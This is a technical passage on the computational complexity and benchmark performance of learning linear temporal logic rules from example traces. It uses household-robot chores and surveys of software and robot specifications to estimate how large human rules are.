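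For the washing rule, b is 1. Over five propositions, there are at most about 1.1 billion simplified formulas without negation that have one ∧ or ∨ and size up to 104. Searching that many is manageable, whereas plain enumeration would never reach the rule. The equivalences differ slightly on finite traces, where G X φ is always false and G F φ means the same as F G φ, but this doesn't add any stretches to consider.

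Bordais and colleagues defend the limit by noting that some families of specifications used by engineers satisfy it, such as GR(1), a class of formulas from which programs can generate controllers automatically. They also observe that their hardness proofs for unlimited binary operators all rely on separating formulas in which the number of these operators grows with the input. The limit helps less in logics that describe branching possibilities, such as CTL, where learning with X remains NP-complete even if formulas contain no binary operators.

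A chain of r subgoals contains r − 1 occurrences of ∧, so three subgoals need a limit of at least 2 and ten need a limit of at least 9. The theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for each limit, but the polynomial raises the number of propositions to the power 3 or 10. With 200 propositions, 200^10 is about 10^23, the same figure as before. The theorem therefore helps with rules that have long exact delays, but is of little use for rules with many subgoals. It does not cover the stricter household rule, because that rule contains an "until".

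### Whether the exponent has to grow

So far, the exponent in the polynomial has always risen with the number of subgoals. Parameterised complexity theory studies whether this rise can be avoided. It measures running time in terms of the input length N and a second number, the parameter k, which is expected to be small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · N^c, where f is any function and the exponent c is the same for every k. An algorithm that takes 2^k · N steps and one that takes N^k steps both run in polynomial time for each fixed k, but when k = 10 and N = 1,000, the first needs about a million steps and the second needs 10^30.

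A small parameter does not guarantee tractability. *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations* (2015) examines two other problems, deciding whether any behaviour satisfies a given LTL formula and checking whether a system satisfies one. Its parameters include the number of propositions and the formula's temporal depth, which is how deeply its temporal operators nest. Both problems are intractable in the parameterised sense for all the fragments and parameters studied. Both start from a given formula, so the results do not carry over to learning. Mascle and colleagues leave the parameterised complexity of learning for future work and suggest the number of traces and the size of the formula as parameters.

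Their theorems still settle part of the question for formula size. If the alphabet is fixed, 4s + 20 is a constant, and the enumeration bound has the form f(k) · N^c, with c = 1. Learning formulas with X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ is therefore fixed-parameter tractable. The same holds if the alphabet can grow but its size counts as a second parameter alongside k.

The answer changes if the alphabet is part of the input. Finding a hitting set of size k is W[2]-complete. W[2] is a class of parameterised problems that contains all the fixed-parameter tractable ones and, most researchers believe, many others. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[2]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[2]. W[2]-hardness is therefore evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm, much as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time one.

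To transfer this hardness to learning, a reduction must keep the new parameter small whenever the old one is small. The reductions from hitting set do this, because the formula has size 2k for F with ∨, or 3k − 1 for F with ∧, regardless of the number of elements. Learning is therefore W[2]-hard in the size of the formula when the alphabet is part of the input. The reduction by Bordais and colleagues produces a formula of size 2k − 1 and extends this result to the full language with negation and "until", as long as several propositions can be true at once. These results follow easily from published reductions, but no published theorem appears to state them.

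A fixed-parameter algorithm is therefore unlikely even for very short formulas. If we also accept the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger but common assumption, then the exponent of N in the running time must grow at least in proportion to k, so trying every choice of subgoals is close to the best possible method in the worst case. This hardness does not depend on the horizon, because the construction by Bordais and colleagues works even with traces of one step.

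The hardness proofs for a fixed alphabet have no such consequence because their formulas are too long. For G with ∨, the proof by Mascle and colleagues needs about 1,200 symbols for each element of the hitting set when there are ten elements to choose from. This count grows with the square of the number of elements available.

The argument that hardness is harmless for short rules therefore depends on the size of the vocabulary. With five or ten relevant propositions, a short rule makes the search feasible, but with hundreds, the rule has to be very short. There are 1.5 × 10^12 formulas of size up to 8 over 200 propositions, and searching them at 100 million per second would take about four hours. Allowing three more symbols multiplies the number of formulas by tens of thousands.

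### Comparing the three costs

A search for a rule with three ordered subgoals over five letters has to cover about 2 million formulas. Doubling the length of the traces doubles the work, doubling the number of letters multiplies it by 9.5, and adding a fourth subgoal multiplies it by 513. With 200 letters instead of five, adding the fourth subgoal multiplies the work by about 80,000.

The cost of search therefore depends mainly on the number of subgoals, and it rises faster with each subgoal when the vocabulary is larger. The horizon matters mainly when the rule specifies exact delays, or when a longer recording adds facts that the rule might mention. A designer can merge repeated steps, shorten the list of propositions and restrict the search to chains, but can't choose the number of subgoals, which depends on what the person wants done.

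## Surveys of written rules: how large they are

Nobody can count the symbols in a rule that exists only in someone's head, so the nearest evidence is what people have written down, such as requirements for software and robots, commands paired with formulas, and definitions of household chores. Most of these collections record the kinds of formula that occur but not their sizes, so the sizes have to come from counting symbols in templates and examples. These counts treat p → q ("if p then q") as ¬p ∨ q, so the arrow adds two symbols.

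### Requirements for software

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, surveyed the formal requirements that people write for software and hardware. They collected 555 specifications from published papers, requests to researchers and mailing lists, and student projects in a graduate course. The specifications came from at least 35 sources and covered systems such as communication protocols, databases and avionics. They compared each one by hand with a list of patterns, which are templates for common requirements, and found a match for 511 (92%). The three most common patterns account for 80% of the sample.

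| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Size | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | q follows every p | G(p → F q) | 6 | 245 |
| Universality | p is always true | G p | 2 | 119 |
| Absence | p is never true | G ¬p | 3 | 85 |
| Existence | p is true at some point | F p | 2 | 26 |
| Precedence | p happens only after q | F p → (¬p U (q ∧ ¬p)) | 11 | 26 |

The table's formulas apply to a whole run, as 438 of the 555 specifications do. If we write every specification in LTL and count each letter as one proposition, the median size is 6, regardless of how large the 44 unmatched specifications are. The real median is probably somewhat higher, because a letter can stand for a combination of propositions.

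Formulas for requirements that apply to only part of a run are longer. The formula for precedence between two events, for example, has size 13. The longest formula that Dwyer and colleagues print allows an elevator to arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. This requirement takes one English sentence and three propositions, but its LTL formula has size 41 because each arrival and departure needs another nested "until".

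Only one of the 555 specifications limits a count in this way. People may seldom want such limits, or may find them hard to write. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Of the specifications that the three researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote before the pattern list existed, 5% applied to only part of a run, compared with 33% of those they wrote afterwards. This group wrote more than half of the sample, so the survey partly reflects its habits.

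### Robot missions

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) did similar work for mobile robots in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. They extracted 245 requirements from 306 robotics papers published between 2013 and 2017 and derived 22 patterns, each with a temporal logic template. The simplest templates are about as small as those for the software patterns. Avoiding a location is G ¬l, of size 3, and an immediate reaction to an event is G(p → q), of size 5. The templates for moving between locations grow with the number of locations.

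| Pattern | Size for n locations | 2 locations | 4 locations | 10 locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all, in any order | 3n − 1 | 5 | 11 | 29 |
| Visit in order, none before its predecessor | 8n − 6 | 10 | 26 | 74 |
| Patrol forever in strict order | 18n − 5 | 31 | 67 | 175 |

A rule requiring a night guard to patrol four rooms in strict order therefore has size 67 in this template. It is easy to state in English because "in strict order" covers many separate prohibitions, such as not entering a room twice before moving on to the next.

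These templates are not always the shortest way to state a requirement. For a robot that must visit the kitchen before the office, Menghi and colleagues give the formula

F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen),

which has size 10. The formula (¬office U kitchen) ∧ F office means the same and has size 7. The same simplification reduces an ordered visit to ten locations from size 74 to size 47. The size of a written formula is therefore only an upper limit on what an exact learner has to find.

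The researchers tested the catalogue on 436 requirements in English, nearly all from applications built with Spectra, a tool for programming robots. They could express 370 of them with the patterns. They could also obtain 1,154 (92%) of 1,251 formal specifications, mostly as reactions of size 5 or 6, but this count relies partly on patterns they added after examining the specifications. The original catalogue, even with simple combinations of its patterns, covered only 424 of the 1,216 formulas from Spectra.

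### Datasets of commands and formulas

Researchers who train programs to translate English into LTL have built much larger collections. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven datasets, three of them from the same team, and prints an example formula from each. The formulas' sizes range from 3, for "Stay in parking lot 4 until you reach car 5", to 10, for a conditional instruction to a rescue robot, with a median of 5.

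The datasets contain much less variety than their sizes suggest. Cleanup World, in which people direct a robot between coloured rooms, pairs 3,371 sentences with only 37 different formulas over four propositions. English and colleagues count 6,414 different formulas in another dataset, Navi, while *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) counts 142. The counts probably differ because the lower one ignores which actions and objects a formula mentions.

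The three new datasets have large vocabularies, with more than 5,000 propositions in the warehouse data, but all their formulas come from 43 templates. A program filled these templates with randomly chosen actions, and a language model removed sentences that made no sense. One surviving example requires a robot, at every moment, to be delivering a chair, waiting or looking for a wine glass. Probably no one has ever wanted a robot to follow this rule, so the size of such a formula is weak evidence of how large human rules are.

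*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) has 1,100 specifications that two experts wrote by hand in ATL, a branching logic related to LTL. Each specification contains about two temporal operators. The experts deliberately used X, F, G and U about equally often, so the mix of operators does not reflect what people need.

Formulas in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) are noticeably larger, with 2 to 10 temporal operators (median 6) nested up to eight levels deep. A chain of six ordered subgoals, which also has six temporal operators, has size 17. GPT-4 generated the formulas, which concern traffic navigation, from 50 templates, so they are weak evidence about what people would ask for. They do show that plausible-looking instructions can have formulas much larger than those in the older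 datasets.

### Household activities

The best evidence about chores comes from BEHAVIOR, a series of benchmarks for simulated household robots. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) chose the 100 activities in *BEHAVIOR* from a survey of how Americans spend their time. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do for them and had non-experts define 1,000 activities. Each definition has a starting condition and a goal condition, both written in a language based on predicate logic.

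| | BEHAVIOR | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 100 | 1,000 |
| Objects per activity | 3–34 (mean 10.5) | 3–47 |
| Kinds of state change per activity | 2–8 | 2–11 |
| Object categories in the benchmark | 391 | 1,949 |

The number of objects gives a rough idea of how large a goal would be in LTL. LTL has no word for "every", so "every plate is in the dishwasher" needs a proposition for each plate, whereas predicate logic can express it in a few symbols however many plates there are. The goal that n such facts hold at once has the form F(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) and size 2n, which is 20 for ten plates and 94 for 47 objects. If the robot's perception system instead outputs "all plates are in the dishwasher" as a single proposition, the size falls to 2. The length of a household rule therefore depends partly on which propositions the designer provides.

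Summary propositions enlarge the vocabulary, but even without them it grows quickly with the number of objects. A relation such as "on top of" yields 90 possible facts for ten objects and 2,162 for 47.

BEHAVIOR goals also leave out most of what makes a rule temporal, because they describe an acceptable final state and allow any way of reaching it. The cup chore becomes "the cup is clean and in the cupboard", or F(clean ∧ stored), which has size 4. A robot that shelves the dirty cup and washes it later satisfies this goal. That is fine for someone who cares only about the result, but we cannot use the definitions to measure how long people's rules are when those rules require a certain order of events or forbid something. *TaskGround* (2026), a newer household benchmark, separates tasks that require only a final state from tasks that also constrain the process.

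*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which has 100 activities and 20,000 human demonstrations totaling 211 million video frames. The average demonstration thus has about 10,500 frames and lasts just under six minutes. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) reports an average length of about 150 steps for BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, based on demonstrations from the 2025 challenge. Dividing time differently can greatly change the horizon without changing the goal.

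Some benchmarks report the number of actions in a task, which is closer to a number of subgoals. According to *Openpi Comet* (2025), tasks in the 2025 challenge typically involve 5 to 10 distinct skills, such as opening a container, and some involve more than 12. *CausGround* (2026) uses 75 household tasks with 3 to 22 actions each and a mean of 8.57. A rule that required nine actions in a fixed order would have size 26, and one that required 22 would have size 65. But the number of actions probably overstates the number of subgoals in the rule, because it comes from a particular way of doing the task. For example, a person who wants the dishes clean may not care which cupboard the robot opens first.

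### Tools and separate requirements

People usually wrote these formulas for a program to read, and the program restricted what they could write. Spectra accepts only GR(1) specifications, in which a requirement concerns the starting state, the relation between one step and the next, or something that must happen infinitely often. Menghi and colleagues say that these limits explain why certain patterns are so common in their data. For example, a person who wants a robot to visit rooms in order has to encode this indirectly in GR(1), and they describe that encoding as complex and error-prone. The formulas in Spectra files are therefore small partly because of the file format.

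Engineers also divide long specifications into many short requirements. The 11 Spectra applications contain between 1 and 159 requirements each, with a median of 29. A robot has to satisfy every requirement in its application, so the complete rule joins them with ∧. If every requirement has size 5, the complete rule has size 173 for the median application and 953 for the largest. The survey of software requirements also lists formulas that are only part of a complete rule. One requires that a server that asks for registration eventually receives it, and according to a note, this formula is repeated for every server. One copy has size 6, and the rule for ten servers has size 69.

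Complete rules of this kind are far too large to find by trying every formula in order of size, but a learner might be able to find their parts separately. Each part of a conjunction must be true of every good run, so the learner can search for small formulas that are true of all good runs and then select enough of them to reject the bad ones. Each search covers formulas of size 5 or 6 instead of 173. Selecting the fewest parts is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard, but a learner can avoid it by accepting a few unnecessary parts. The size of each part matters more to such a learner than the size of the whole rule.

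### Conditions that people leave out

Written requirements are often incomplete even when their authors have no tool in mind. "Visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not imply an order. When two of the researchers who worked on the mission patterns independently translated the 370 requirements that their catalogue could express, they chose the same patterns for only 112. At least one of them considered another 102 ambiguous. They chose different patterns for the remaining 156, though neither considered those ambiguous. Counting the symbols in one translator's formula therefore does not establish the size of the rule that the original author intended.

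People also omit conditions because they take them for granted. Even the stricter household rule, which keeps the dirty cup off the shelf, omits some. Most people would also expect the robot not to break the cup, put it away wet or leave the tap running. These expectations add three propositions: *broken* (the cup is broken), *dry* (the cup is dry) and *tap* (the tap is on).

| Condition | Formula | Size |
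|---|---|---|
| Stricter household rule | (¬store U wash) ∧ F store ∧ G ¬nursery | 11 |
| The cup never breaks | G ¬broken | 3 |
| The cup is dry whenever the robot puts it away | G(store → dry) | 5 |
| The tap is off at the end | G F ¬tap | 4 |

Joining the four formulas takes three more symbols, so the complete rule has size 26. Combining the conditions that begin with G gives a shorter equivalent:

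(¬store U wash) ∧ F store ∧ G(¬(nursery ∨ broken) ∧ (store → dry) ∧ F ¬tap).

This formula has size 22, twice the size of the stricter rule, and the vocabulary doubles from three propositions to six. At 100 million formulas per second, a program can check every formula up to the size of the stricter rule in about 15 seconds. There are about 10²² formulas of size up to 22 over six propositions, and checking them without removing duplicates would take around three million years.

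The list has no obvious end, since the robot should also not flood the kitchen, wake the baby or use bleach on the cup. In the shorter formula, each additional prohibition adds only two symbols and one proposition, so twenty more would increase the size from 22 to 62. A single proposition for "the robot has damaged something" could replace many of these, but the perception system would then have to determine what counts as damage.

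The BEHAVIOR benchmarks show how much a written goal can omit. In the 2026 challenge, an episode counts as a full success if every condition in the goal is true. A robot that knocks over a lamp while loading the dishwasher can still get full marks, unless the goal mentions the lamp. The people who defined these activities presumably cared about broken lamps but had no reason to mention them.

Short written rules are still relevant, because a designer could program general conditions such as "do not break things" once for all tasks. The learner would then have to find only the task-specific conditions, which for the cup would be a formula of size 9 or 11. The premise that human rules are short is more plausible for these conditions than for everything a person would object to.

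### Where the premise holds

There is good evidence that single software requirements (median size about 6) and simple navigation commands are small. Goals about the final state of a household are also small if they involve few objects or the designer supplies suitable summary propositions. Complete specifications for robot applications are often not small, although their individual parts usually are. Patrols in strict order and limits on how often something may happen can be long in LTL even when their English descriptions are short.

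None of these collections provides a size distribution for rules about long household tasks with both a required order and things to avoid. The household definitions come from ordinary people but contain little about order, while the collections with richer temporal rules come from engineers, experts and language models. To measure the size of these rules, researchers would have to ask people for a rule, show them runs that satisfy it but go wrong in other ways, and add each condition they had left out.

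## Benchmark tests of exact and heuristic learners

The search times calculated so far are for an ideal program that checks 100 million formulas per second and never runs out of memory. Researchers have also timed real programs on thousands of samples. These tests show which samples are hard in practice and how much a learner gains by not guaranteeing a minimal formula.

### Scarlet and two exact learners

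Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) compared their heuristic learner, Scarlet, with two exact learners, Flie and SysLite, in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. Flie is Neider and Gavran's SAT-based program, and SysLite enumerates formulas. The researchers generated 256 samples from eight of the formulas that Dwyer and colleagues collected, with 50 to 2,000 traces per sample and 8 to 15 steps per trace. With a 15-minute limit, Flie ran out of time on 85 samples, SysLite on 36 and Scarlet on 13. On the 170 samples that all three finished, they returned no formula larger than size 7.

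The exact learners were therefore reliable only for formulas about as long as a single software requirement. They already had trouble with three ordered subgoals, which take a formula of size 8, although an ideal enumerator would find such a formula in a fraction of a second.

Scarlet gets further by searching mainly for "directed" formulas, which list conditions that must hold in a fixed order, possibly with minimum gaps between them. F(wash ∧ F store) is directed, but F wash ∧ F store is not, because it allows either order. Scarlet takes its candidates from the sample, so it skips sequences that never occur there, and it joins the most promising candidates with ∧ and ∨. It outputs the first separating formula it finds and then looks for smaller ones, so a user who stops it early usually still gets an answer. On the 243 samples where it finished, it found its final formula after 10.8 seconds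 on average and spent another 14 seconds looking for a smaller one.

Scarlet doesn't guarantee minimal formulas, but on these samples its formulas were nearly as short as the exact learners'. They were equally short in 150 of the 170 cases, and their average size was 3.21 compared with 3.07. Scarlet's limited expressiveness is a bigger drawback. It doesn't use "until" and cannot put F inside G, so it cannot return G(p → F q), the most common pattern in the survey of software requirements, or the stricter household rule as written.

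Raha and colleagues also found that Scarlet's running time grew almost linearly with the number of traces, quadratically with their length, and almost exponentially with the size of the formula, which they varied from two subgoals to five. With three subgoals in any order, Scarlet handled 50,000 traces of 10 steps. With three subgoals in a fixed order, it failed on 6,000 or more traces, and on 200 traces of 50 steps. A real program can thus be more sensitive to trace length than plain enumeration, whose running time grows only linearly with it.

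### The GPU enumerator and Bolt

*LTL learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) moved enumeration to graphics processors, which can check many formulas in parallel. The program stores a formula's truth values on a trace as a row of bits, so a few machine instructions can evaluate an operator at every step at once. For example, computing F on a trace of 64 steps takes six rounds of combining the row with a shifted copy of itself.

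To save memory, the program pseudo-randomly discards some new formulas, and it divides large samples into smaller ones and combines the results. Either shortcut can make the program miss a minimal formula. It guarantees minimality only if a formula's truth values on the whole sample fit into 126 bits. The four household traces, with 11 steps in total, meet this condition, but ten traces of 16 steps each do not.

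Bolt, the learner by Bathie and colleagues, runs on an ordinary processor. It first enumerates all formulas up to size 8, keeping only one from each group with the same truth values throughout the sample. If none of them separates the sample, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and only combines the formulas it already has using ∧ and ∨. This requires only each formula's truth value at the first step of each trace, so a sample of twenty 64-step traces takes 20 bits per formula instead of 1,280. Formulas that differ only at later steps also become interchangeable, which reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average in a trial on 780 tasks.

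Bolt builds combinations of the enumerated formulas in order of size and keeps only the 100 of each size that classify the most traces correctly, a method called beam search. If it has found no separating formula by size 70, it splits the positive or the negative traces in half, solves the two smaller problems and joins their solutions. Given enough time, this produces a separating formula whenever some combination of the enumerated formulas separates the traces, but the result may be long.

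This design suits rules that consist of many short conditions. The complete rule for the cup, which includes that it must not break and that the tap must be off at the end, is a conjunction of six parts, each of size 5 or less. Plain enumeration could not reach the whole rule in any reasonable time. But there are only about 18 million formulas of size up to 8 over the rule's six propositions, so Bolt could list all the parts quickly and then look for the right combination. Bolt would return all six parts only if the bad runs made each of them necessary.

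### Results on 15,595 tasks

Bathie and colleagues tested Bolt on ten families of tasks, assembled from public benchmarks and one family of their own. The traces have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and most samples contain 5, 20 or 100 traces of each label. Each learner had 60 seconds per task. Bolt solved 14,374 of the 15,595 tasks (92%), and Scarlet solved 11,468 (74%).

| Family | Rule behind the traces | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
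|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | classic software patterns | 81 | 74 | 81 |
| Ordered Sequence | a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subword | subgoals in a fixed order | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 |
| Subset | subgoals in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| Hamming | none; one good trace and slightly altered copies | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| Two counter families and Nim | counting, and the game of Nim | 127 | 47 | 51 |
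| Random conjuncts | several formulas joined by ∧ | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
| Random Boolean combinations | small patterns combined at random | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks. It solved the tasks based on classic patterns in under 0.01 seconds on average and the Ordered Sequence tasks in 0.28 seconds. But random conjuncts make up more than half of the benchmark and strongly affect the totals. Without them, Bolt's success rate is 85% and Scarlet's is 53%.

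The name "Ordered Sequence" is slightly misleading for chores, because the formula a₀ U (a₁ U a₂) is true of a run that starts with a₂ and skips a₀ and a₁. A rule such as "wash the cup, then put it away" belongs to the Subword family, and a checklist that the robot may complete in any order belongs to Subset. Bolt needed 8.6 seconds on average for the Subword tasks it solved, longer than for any other family, and it failed on 40% of the Subset tasks.

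The GPU enumerator did better than Bolt on short traces, solving 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks with fewer than 64 steps, while Bolt solved 10,259. Most of the gap comes from Subset, where the GPU enumerator solved 1,174 of 1,200 tasks and Bolt solved 710. The GPU enumerator could not run on the other 4,557 tasks because its current version does not accept traces of 64 steps or more. This is an engineering limit and isn't evidence of how hard those tasks are. The GPU enumerator is also highly parallel, while Bolt uses no parallel hardware, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better.

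Bathie and colleagues divided the size of each returned formula by the size of the shortest one that any of their runs found for that task. The average ratio was 1.01 for Bolt and 1.15 for Scarlet. Scarlet's ratio was highest on Ordered Sequence (1.70), as one would expect from a learner without "until". Bolt's highest ratio was 1.16, on the Hamming tasks.

These ratios compare each formula with the shortest known one, which may not be the minimum. If only Bolt solved a task, its formula was compared only with those from Bolt's own runs under other settings, so the ratio is likely to be close to 1 whether or not a much shorter formula exists. The ratios are better evidence for tasks that several programs solved. On those, Bolt usually came close to the shortest known formula, although the approximation theorems make a general guarantee unlikely.

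Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt with the combination stage switched off, which makes it an exact learner. In this mode it either returned a minimal formula or ran out of time, and it solved fewer tasks. The combination stage therefore lets Bolt solve more hard samples, but with slightly larger formulas.

### Where Bolt runs out of time

Of the 1,221 tasks Bolt failed, 914 belong to Subset and Hamming, which together make up only 15% of the benchmark. Subtracting its results on shorter traces from its overall results shows how much the horizon mattered.

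| Family | Solved, under 64 steps | Solved, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 284 of 320 (89%) | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| Subset | 710 of 1,200 (59%) | 372 of 600 (62%) |
| All others | 9,265 of 9,518 (97%) | 3,723 of 3,777 (99%) |

Outside the Hamming family, longer traces made almost no difference. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the horizon matters little if the rule does not grow with it. However, the benchmark covers a narrow range of trace lengths, and recordings of household tasks can have thousands of steps.

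In a Hamming task, the negative traces are copies of the positive trace with a few truth values changed. The traces don't follow a short rule, and a longer trace has more places where a change can occur. A separating formula probably has to check more of these places, so here the formula grows with the horizon. The hard samples for X with ∧ in the proofs by Mascle and colleagues have the same form.

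Subset tasks resemble the hitting set problem, since the learner must choose checklist items so that every bad run misses one of them. Scarlet considers formulas such as F a₁ from the start and can join them at once, which may be why it beats Bolt on this family. Bolt first enumerates all formulas up to size 8. Going from five propositions to ten increases their number from about 10 million to 92 million, so when a checklist has many items, the enumeration may use up the minute before Bolt joins anything. With 200 propositions, Bolt would need a size limit much lower than 8.

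Hamming and Subset samples are hard because they can contain many bad runs that fail in different small ways, with no small formula that rejects them all. A careful teacher might also show a robot many near misses, such as a run that is perfect except that the robot puts the cup away wet. These examples would resemble Hamming samples but should be easier to learn from, because the teacher's rule separates them from the good runs and may be short. The difficulty of Hamming samples is therefore more of a concern for learning from arbitrary labels than from careful teaching.

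The counter and Nim families contain few tasks. Bolt solved 22 of 63 Nim tasks in a few milliseconds each and none of the others within a minute. The unsolved tasks presumably need formulas too long or too deeply nested for its search. On the solved tasks, Bolt had tried only very short formulas before it stopped, and a few symbols can hardly describe a game of Nim.

### The precedent of automata

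Heuristics have also done far better at learning finite automata than worst-case theorems such as Pitt and Warmuth's might suggest. Kevin Lang reported in 1992 that a simple algorithm could approximately learn random automata from a small fraction of all possible traces. The algorithm starts with a tree that contains every trace in the sample and merges its states as long as no positive trace ends up in the same state as a negative one.

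In 1997, the Abbadingo One competition invited researchers to learn random automata, some with several hundred states. The winning programs merged states, choosing the merges that the training labels supported best. In random automata, two different states usually behave differently on many short continuations, so a wrong merge soon leads to a contradiction. The automata in hardness proofs are designed to lack this property.

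Both histories show that hardness proofs are a poor guide to how hard it is to learn from typical samples. Neither shows that human rules are typical, since people don't choose formulas or automata at random. The competition had one advantage over the Bolt benchmark, because entrants had to label unseen traces with at least 99% accuracy, and an automaton that only fitted the training sample scored nothing.

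### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks can learn a formula without searching through candidates one by one. According to the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), researchers have mainly used graph neural networks, which they train to classify the traces before turning the network's weights into a formula. These learners cannot guarantee that the formula fits the sample, but they can produce reasonably good formulas from large, noisy samples.

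In early neural learners, the extracted formula could also behave differently from the network. Wan et al. (2024), in *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding*, restricted the weights so that each permitted setting corresponds to exactly one formula. They report accuracy up to 7% better than earlier methods. Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt only with Scarlet and the GPU enumerator, so their benchmark does not show how well neural learners would do on the same tasks.

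Tolerating errors matters for human data because a single wrong label can stop the intended rule from separating the sample, but it doesn't require a neural network. Scarlet can accept a formula that misclassifies up to a chosen share of the traces. With this share set to 1%, 5% or 10%, it was faster than a tool based on MaxSAT, a version of SAT in which the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Valizadeh and colleagues conjecture that enumeration becomes exponentially easier as the permitted share of errors rises.

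Researchers have mostly used language models to translate English requirements into LTL. *LTLGuard* (2026), for example, combines compact language models with symbolic reasoning to write formulas. Success at translation is weak evidence that a model can learn from traces, since the English sentence already contains much of the rule's structure.

A language model could still help a trace learner by proposing candidate formulas. Checking a formula against the sample takes very little time, so wrong proposals can be rejected quickly. The model could also use information that a size-based learner lacks, such as that people wash cups before putting them away. Bolt's benchmark could not measure this advantage properly, because propositions with names like a₀ and a₁ give no hint of what people would want. A test with meaningful names would be more informative, especially if it included some unusual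 rules, because a model that relies on what people generally want might overlook what a particular person wants.

Users can also supply such knowledge themselves. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that lets users restrict the form of the formula, for example by requiring it to begin with G or mention a particular proposition. The learner is intended for experts in formal logic, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that other tools could translate non-experts' requests into these restrictions.

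### Separation without recovery

A learner solves a task in the Bolt benchmark if it returns a separating formula within a minute, whether or not that formula is equivalent to the one that generated the traces. For the Nim tasks that Bolt solved instantly, the two formulas are almost certainly not equivalent.

The way researchers generate samples can make the difference large. Early benchmarks drew random traces and labelled them with a chosen formula. Raha and colleagues observed that much smaller formulas could often separate the resulting samples. They instead convert the formula into an automaton and draw separately from the traces it accepts and those it rejects. Bathie and colleagues do the same for most families. This method quickly produces enough traces with each label, but randomly drawn negative traces may still be too easy to reject.

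If we choose 16-step runs that violate the household rule F(wash ∧ F store) ∧ G ¬nursery uniformly at random, each proposition is true about half the time, and only about one run in 65,000 avoids the nursery throughout. In a sample with 100 of these bad runs, all of them will almost certainly enter the nursery, so the formula G ¬nursery, of size 3, separates the sample. A learner that returned this formula would get a perfect score, even though the formula accepts runs in which the robot never touches the cup.

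A learner's design can also keep it from finding the intended rule. Suppose a person wants the robot to fetch, wash, dry and store a cup in that order. This chain has size 11, so Bolt does not list it in its first stage. Chains of three subgoals have size 8, and Bolt can join those. But a robot that washes, fetches, dries, washes, stores and then dries completes every set of three subgoals in the right order without completing all four in order. Bolt could therefore join all four of the shorter chains and still accept this run. No other combination of such chains with ∧ and ∨ is equivalent to the full chain either. Bolt might find an equivalent formula of another kind, but its score would not reward that equivalence.

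Heuristic learners sometimes recover the original formula. On samples that Raha and colleagues generated from a checklist of five items, Scarlet found exactly that checklist in 0.7 seconds on average, then spent the rest of its 15 minutes looking for a shorter formula. There were only five such samples, each with 200 traces, but they show that a learner can find the right rule long before it can determine whether the rule is minimal.

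Measuring recovery more widely would be easy for most of the benchmark. The formula behind each task is available, and a program can convert it and the learned formula into automata and test whether they accept the same traces. The program could also count how often the two disagree on new traces, as in the automaton competition, to distinguish a small mistake from a useless rule.

A perfect score on such a test would measure performance only on program-generated traces. A robot in a real home might stay out of the nursery in nearly every run, including those where it puts the cup away dirty. That sample, unlike the random one, would give a learner no reason to include G ¬nursery in the rule.

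## Cases in which the learned rule fits the traces but misses the intent

A learner can fit every trace in a sample and still return the wrong rule, for two reasons. It may miss a short formula and return a long one that merely describes the examples. Or it may find the shortest formula when the person meant a longer one that fits the same traces. A better search algorithm can correct only the first error.

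### Formulas that memorise the sample

As *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) explains, inference is trivial if formulas may have any size, because some large formula always classifies every trace correctly. Zhang and colleagues write one out. It combines formulas φ(a, b), each true of a good run a and false of a bad run b, using "and" across the bad runs and then "or" across the good ones:

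⋁ₐ ⋀_b φ(a, b).

A learner that splits hard samples can end up with a formula of exactly this form. If Bolt has to keep splitting until only one good and one bad run remain, it uses the smallest formula it has that separates those two. For the four household traces, such formulas are *wash*, X store, ¬store and ¬wash, and joining them gives

(wash ∧ X store) ∨ (¬store ∧ ¬wash).

This is the same nearly worthless formula that the recipe by Neider and Gavran produces. It accepts bad runs and also rejects good ones, such as {wash}, ∅, {store}, in which the robot washes the cup, pauses and puts it away. That run is one of the good runs in the sample with its initial pause removed.

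Bolt would not need to split such a small sample, but fully splitting a sample of 20 good and 20 bad runs could produce a formula with 400 parts. The household rule has size 9 regardless of the number of traces, so a formula that keeps growing as traces are added probably encodes the individual traces rather than the rule.

Splitting the good runs is riskier than splitting the bad ones, because the learner then joins the resulting formulas with "or", and each formula may describe only one or two good runs. If it splits only the bad runs, it joins the formulas with "and", so each must be true of every good run. Many human rules have this second form, such as the list of conditions for the cup.

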